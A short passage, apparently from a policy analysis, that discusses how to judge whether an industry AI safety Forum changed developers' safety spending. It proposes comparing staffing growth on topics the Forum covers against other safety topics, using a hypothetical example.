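A comparison of safety budgets before and after the Forum was founded would still not show whether it changed developers' spending on safety. Developers were growing quickly and might have hired more safety researchers even without the Forum. They could also change the figures by changing what they count as safety work.

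A better test would compare topics within the same company. The agreement covers attacks on models and a few extreme dangers, but not problems such as biased decisions. Suppose a member's staff on covered topics grew from 40 to 44 in the two years after March 2025, while its staff on other safety topics grew from 40 to 60. That would suggest sharing had replaced some of the company's own work. It wouldn't be proof, because concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks rose in the same period for other reasons, which would tend to hide a reduction. Members could publish these numbers without revealing any research, and the Forum could collect them from all six members.
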